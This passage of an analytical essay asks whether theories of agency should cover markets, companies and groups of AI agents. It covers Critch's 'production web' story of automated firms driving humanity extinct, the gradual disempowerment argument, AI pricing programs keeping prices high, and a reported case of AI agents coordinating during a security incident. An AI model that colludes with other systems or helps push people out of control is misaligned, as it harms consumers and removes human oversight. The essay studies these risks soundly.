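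| Capacity to act | Traders' money and goods | Staff, money and legal rights | Email and the bakery's account with its suppliers |

The profile shows that bakers and shoppers do the planning in the bread market, and that separate departments do it in the airline. It also shows what Pip's owner could change. Taking away the email account would remove most of Pip's capacity to act but leave its planning intact, whereas new instructions would change its goals.

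The components aren't fully independent, however. A good planner may make plans to improve its own awareness, so the parts work better if they suit one another. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also worry that developers might find it hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals, so a company that bought only planning might get a system with goals as well.

A four-part profile also omits some important properties. Chai and Railton's seven capacities add learning and freedom from outside control, but neither list covers consistent preferences, the subject of coherence arguments, or which channels of influence a system uses, which is Demski's question. Anyone with those concerns has to add rows, and a profile that covered everyone's concerns would be too long to use.

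### Is a standard term worth having?

A shared term would help researchers find one another's work. When Ryan Kidd and his colleague searched the economics literature, for example, they concentrated on representative agents and not on excess demand. Different vocabularies make such gaps more likely, though they may not have caused this one. With a shared term, authors would also not have to define their subject again in every paper.

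But a new term would at first only add a seventh entry to the table. Its inventor would have to decide whether it covered thermostats, and researchers who disagreed would probably keep their own word. A single term can also hide useful differences. An economist may treat an ant colony as a market in which scent trails work like prices, while a biologist treats it as one organism and a cognitive scientist treats the trails as its memory. Each description helps with different predictions, so a reader who learns only that the colony is an agent doesn't know which predictions to make.

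The lack of a standard term causes fewer problems if authors define whatever word they use and keep to that meaning. "Utility maximiser" is worth keeping for the ideal because it has an exact definition. "Pseudo-agent" is convenient for introducing the rest, but it is too broad to base an argument on, so in an argument it is better to describe the system's behaviour. For example, "If the usual miller is closed, Pip will use its notes and email to find another" is much easier to test than "Pip is an agent", and nobody will mistake it for a claim that Pip would resist being switched off.

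## Should a theory of agents cover them?

Careful definitions prevent confusion about markets, companies and language models, but they don't settle whether a theory of agents should explain such systems. Wentworth thinks it should. He told Soares that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, lacked even a basic theory of agents because they had overlooked systems like markets. Soares accepted that such systems exist but doubted that they mattered much for AI safety.

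### Does a theory of the ideal describe anything?

One argument for coverage builds on Grace's claim that every goal-directed thing that physically exists is a pseudo-agent:

1. A theory describes only the things that meet its definitions.
2. Nothing that acts in the open world is a utility maximiser.
3. So a theory of utility maximisers alone describes nothing that acts in the open world.

Wentworth took a similar view. He accepted that the ideal agent may be a good standard for how a system ought to act, but said the world is full of systems that merely avoid exploitation. He suspected that even individual traders are more like markets than ideal agents.

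The first premise is too strict, because scientists get a lot of use out of ideals that nothing meets. The textbook formula for a pendulum assumes an infinitely small swing. A real swing of 20 degrees to each side takes less than 1 percent longer than the formula predicts, and a swing of 90 degrees takes 18 percent longer. Physicists can calculate these errors in advance, so they know when the formula is safe to use. The theory of ideal agents has no such correction. Knowing that a supermarket chain isn't a utility maximiser doesn't tell economists how far its prices will be from the most profitable ones. They had to find that out from sales records. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to study how real systems depart from the ideal, but it doesn't show that the ideal is useless.

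### Learning from markets, bacteria and people

We can observe markets and bacteria now, but not yet AI systems far more capable than people. If future AI shares some structure with markets and bacteria, studying them should teach us something about it. Wentworth hoped to learn about AI from the energy "market" inside a bacterium and from how the organs of a body share energy. The pancreas and the thalamus, in the brain, don't make private deals over ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, even if both might gain. Soares replied that it is no coincidence that AI threatens humanity and pancreases don't.

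That reply misses part of the point, since a system can be instructive without being dangerous. Geneticists learned a great deal about human inheritance from fruit flies. But researchers have to check separately whether each lesson carries over. For example, incomplete preferences matter for both markets and Thornley's machines, but Petersen's limit on trammelling applies much better to the machines.

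Wentworth also argued from human values. An AI system meant to serve people has to work out what they want, mostly from what they say and do. People are not utility maximisers, so a system that assumes they are will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose someone buys cigarettes every morning and pays for a course on giving up smoking every Tuesday. If an assistant assumes that the person has one fixed scale of value, it has to treat one of these purchases as a mistake or invent a scale on which both make sense. It has a better chance of helping if it allows for conflict within the person.

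Such errors could affect people besides the smoker. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI shoppers that get their customers' preferences slightly wrong. Each customer receives a worse basket of goods, and prices may stop reflecting what people want. The effect on prices disappears if every shopper is small compared with the market and their errors are independent and average to zero, but thousands of copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors.

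This is a good argument for a realistic theory of people, which psychologists and behavioural economists already work on. It supports a theory of markets only if people are like markets inside. Wentworth was willing to bet that the market model describes most people better than the ideal agent model does, but that is a question about psychology that studying markets alone won't settle.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

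Andrew Critch, who worked with Stuart Russell to prove the theorem about Alice, Bob and the cake, has a different reason for looking beyond single agents. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

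His main example is a story in which software takes over the work of managers, and companies that use less of it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another ever faster, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people cheap goods, so few people object, and regulators can't follow what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines don't, and humanity dies out. It also dies out in two other versions of the story. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate themselves to avoid losing the companies' business.

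Critch infers that competitive pressure could cause the disaster even if different companies played each part. Correcting or closing any one company would not prevent it, and a theory that examines agents one at a time would miss the cause. He thinks people should still try to give every system good goals, but also reduce the competitive pressure. Changing the whole arrangement may even be easier than changing one member, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

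Critics replied that the story depends on an unstated assumption that the machines are badly aligned. They argued that if an automated company really served its shareholders, its AI chief executive would tell the board that the water was running out, and would put as much effort into securing water as into building factories. They also thought a company would need to give up very little growth to keep serving people.

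Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. If a company keeps 99.99 percent of what its owners care about at each step, about 37 percent is left after 10,000 steps and practically nothing after a million. This holds only if nobody corrects the errors along the way. In Critch's account, the board used to correct them in regular meetings with the AI chief executive, but stopped holding the meetings because rival companies were moving faster without theirs. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on this, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

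Both sides therefore accept that the disaster would involve a failure to bargain, but disagree about how likely that failure is. If Soares is right that capable traders take guaranteed gains, the automated companies should reach an agreement. The production web depends on companies being clever enough to run the economy without people but unable to make a deal that all their owners want.

It also doesn't follow that a theory of *agents* should cover such processes. Critch thinks calling them agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped him develop the idea, explains that in these cases roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than facts about particular agents do. One would ask whether there are monopolies, unions and effective regulators before asking what any one company is like.

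### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument of this kind. In a shortened form, it runs:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they can't function without human work and cooperation.
2. AI will take over more and more of that work, because companies and countries that use it will outcompete those that don't.
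3. People will then have less influence over each of these systems, and the loss of influence over one will make it harder to control the others.
4. So humanity could permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

Workers receive around 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as staff and as customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues note that states that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. They expect something similar of a government that lived off taxes on AI companies.

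One part of the system can't easily protect people from another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would keep them out of poverty. But the government would no longer depend on its citizens, who would rely on it for their income. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so making each one obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

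Kulveit is sceptical of the hope that a personal AI representative, loyal only to its user, would restore the balance, because companies and states are also agents that pursue goals, and they would have representatives too. At present, someone who sues a large company faces human lawyers and may sometimes outwit them. With AI lawyers, the company could pay for much more computing power than the individual. Its representatives could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of individuals would still have to work out how to cooperate. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need institutions, perhaps something like a state, designed to protect their influence.

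The sociological objection to these scenarios is that people notice what is happening to them and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Social movements, political conflict and changes in public opinion can slow or reverse a trend. People also react to what they expect to happen. For example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Widespread fear of losing control to AI might therefore cause an upheaval before AI systems are capable of taking control.

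Jedlička is right that the argument depends heavily on resistance failing. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI-powered surveillance and police forces to make protest less effective, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments. Whether resistance would fail is partly an empirical question. To answer it, researchers would need to know when unhappy people become an organised group that can act, something a wider theory of agents is supposed to explain.

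### Reasons to leave them out

Soares leaves out markets and organs mainly because he isn't afraid of them. He expects any AI system powerful enough to end the present period of danger to take every certain gain it can find, whereas markets and organs fail to take many. If the theory is meant to prepare people for dangerous AI, it can concentrate on ideal agents.

The weak point in Soares's argument is the assumption that a system has to be this thorough to be dangerous. Companies in the production web could miss some profits, as supermarket chains do, and still push people out of the economy. They would only have to do better than companies run by people. The argument works best for a single AI system that has to outwit all of humanity at once.

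A related argument is that pseudo-agents won't last, because capable systems will change themselves or sign contracts to take the gains they now pass up. AI agents may find this easier than human traders do. Hadfield and Koh describe games in which each program can read the other's source code before it acts. This lets the programs make the kind of binding promise that traders with vetoes need. Two such programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can check that the other will cooperate too.

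But being able to make firm commitments can also stop agents from cooperating. Suppose two people each send a program to divide 100 dollars. A program that will never accept less than 70 does well against one that accepts any offer, so both people have a reason to send the first kind. If both do, the programs reach no deal and neither person gets anything. Hadfield and Koh warn that freedom to choose an AI agent's preferences could start a race to the bottom of this kind. Even if capable systems do eventually merge into something like an ideal agent, people would have to live with the pseudo-agents until then, and gradual disempowerment could happen before the merger.

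Other critics worry that the subject is too broad. A theory can predict only what follows from the features its subjects share. Thermostats, markets, companies and people seem to share little beyond a tendency towards certain outcomes, so a theory of all of them might predict almost nothing else. This is a fair complaint about some definitions of agency, but a broad theory can succeed if it is about one property that people can measure, such as a delay in feedback. A thermostat with a slow sensor overheats the room and then lets it get too cold. Farmers who decide how many pigs to raise from today's price produce too many when the price is high, and too few after it collapses. Engineers and economists can explain both with the same theory of delayed feedback, and can predict that a shorter delay will usually make the swings smaller.

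Finally, economists, lawyers and sociologists have studied markets and organisations for a long time, so AI researchers who start from scratch may only repeat their work. Jedlička makes a similar complaint about forecasts of AI's effects on society. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that AI researchers have treated agency as a property of individuals and ignored decades of social science. Debreu's theorem was overlooked in the search for a proof about representative agents, which suggests that they have a point.

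Those fields have mostly studied groups of humans, though, and Hadfield and Koh, writing for economists, expect to need new methods for groups of machines. An AI agent may be able to erase its own memories or change its own preferences halfway through a negotiation. Small differences between its behaviour and a person's can also become large when many agents interact. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can perfectly distinguish normal machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over, and in every stable outcome the economy makes only machines and people consume nothing. The standard theorem that competitive markets are efficient fails completely in this model. The older fields are the right place to start, but their results may not hold when programs replace people.

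### Do groups of AI agents act as one?

Researchers can now test some of these arguments on groups of AI agents. In August 2026, METR reported that many OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another during a security incident that July. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents in List and Pettit's sense, either by design or by growing out of a market in AI services.

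Coordination alone doesn't show that a group is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a test based on how much the members reveal about some outcome $Y$. For two members, $X_1$ and $X_2$, the total information divides into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique to } X_1 + \text{unique to } X_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

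Suppose two people each toss a coin, and $Y$ is whether the coins match. An observer learns nothing about $Y$ from seeing one coin but can determine it from seeing both, so all the information is synergistic. If the second person had instead copied the first coin and $Y$ were how that coin landed, all the information would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas count a group's behaviour as emergent only if it carries some synergistic information about the outcome that matters for the task. They note that members who all behave identically can't provide any.

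In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each picked a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

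Riedl divided 600 groups of agents equally among three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, with an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl measured how well a group's error in one round predicted its error in the next, then subtracted what each member's guess predicted separately. Any remainder is a sign of synergy.

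Riedl found such signs in all three conditions, but they were faint. Only about 3.5 percent of the groups individually showed a significant effect at the usual 5 percent threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. In the groups given it, the guesses of any three agents tended to predict the group's next error, while in the other two conditions they predicted practically nothing. The agents given this instruction also settled into more distinct roles. Riedl concludes that changing the prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

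But the integrated groups didn't solve the game significantly more often. Success depended on both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different roles combined with a shared aim. He used only one kind of task, and he points out that synergy also occurs in very simple systems, including models of how diseases spread. His test therefore measures how closely the members' behaviour fits together. It can't show that the group has a goal, and in this game the goal came from the instructions.

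*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a formal way to assess when several language-model agents, each with its own prompt and objective, act as though they were one agent with a coherent goal, and what that goal would be. Under some conditions, the method can also rule out that they are acting as one agent. This could be useful for debate, a safety technique in which AI systems argue with each other, because developers want to know that the debaters aren't jointly pursuing some other goal.

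Pricing programs show why it matters whether a group has a goal. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite similar evidence from German petrol stations after they began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. One explanation, which involves no group goal, is that each program tries too few alternatives to discover that undercutting the others would be profitable. If so, making the programs explore more should lower prices, and some research suggests that it does. If the programs had instead formed a cartel with a goal of its own, as an observer might conclude, it would be expected to find another way to keep prices high.

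### Prediction, responsibility and design

The case for covering markets and groups of programs depends on what people want from a theory of agents. If they want predictions, whether to treat a system as an agent depends on what is about to change, as it did with the thermostat. Both explanations of the petrol stations predict high prices next week, so a driver planning a trip can use either, but a regulator who is about to change the programs has to choose between them.

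Deciding who is responsible is a different task. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status that people give one another, closely tied to who must answer for what, rather than a quantity inside a machine. They warn that a company which convinces the public that its models are agents may escape blame for what the models do. This is persuasive about blame. If Pip orders 2,000 sacks instead of 20, somebody has to decide whether the bakery, the developer of the model or the maker of the scaffold should pay, and they can't decide that from Pip's score on a test of goal-directedness. The argument is less persuasive about prediction, because Pip will phone another miller when its email fails, whatever status anyone gives it.

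A narrow theory is better for assigning responsibility. A company can pay a fine and change its procedures, but a market can do neither, nor can a set of pricing programs owned by different companies. In the production web, each company contributes a little to the disaster and none is the main cause, so looking for a culprit would achieve little. A government could still make all the companies follow the same rules.

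Designers need the widest coverage, because they can change how agents interact as well as what each agent wants. They can't rely on testing agents separately, since *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models judge a moral dilemma differently when they discuss it in a group than when they are alone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes that AI agents trade with one another in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human economy. The important quantity is its permeability, or how much events on one side can affect the other. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, but AI agents can make thousands of decisions far faster than a person can check them, so designers have to set limits beforehand. For example, bakeries might let assistants like Pip bargain freely over flour, but cap their daily spending and have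 a person approve any unusually large order.

Such limits cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look harder for ways round them as the cost rises. They recommend taxing revenue from AI and having humans oversee critical decisions, but they regard measures that only restrict AI as temporary. They also want research into "ecosystem alignment", or keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values. If only one country restricts AI, it might preserve its citizens' influence over their government but lose power to other countries.
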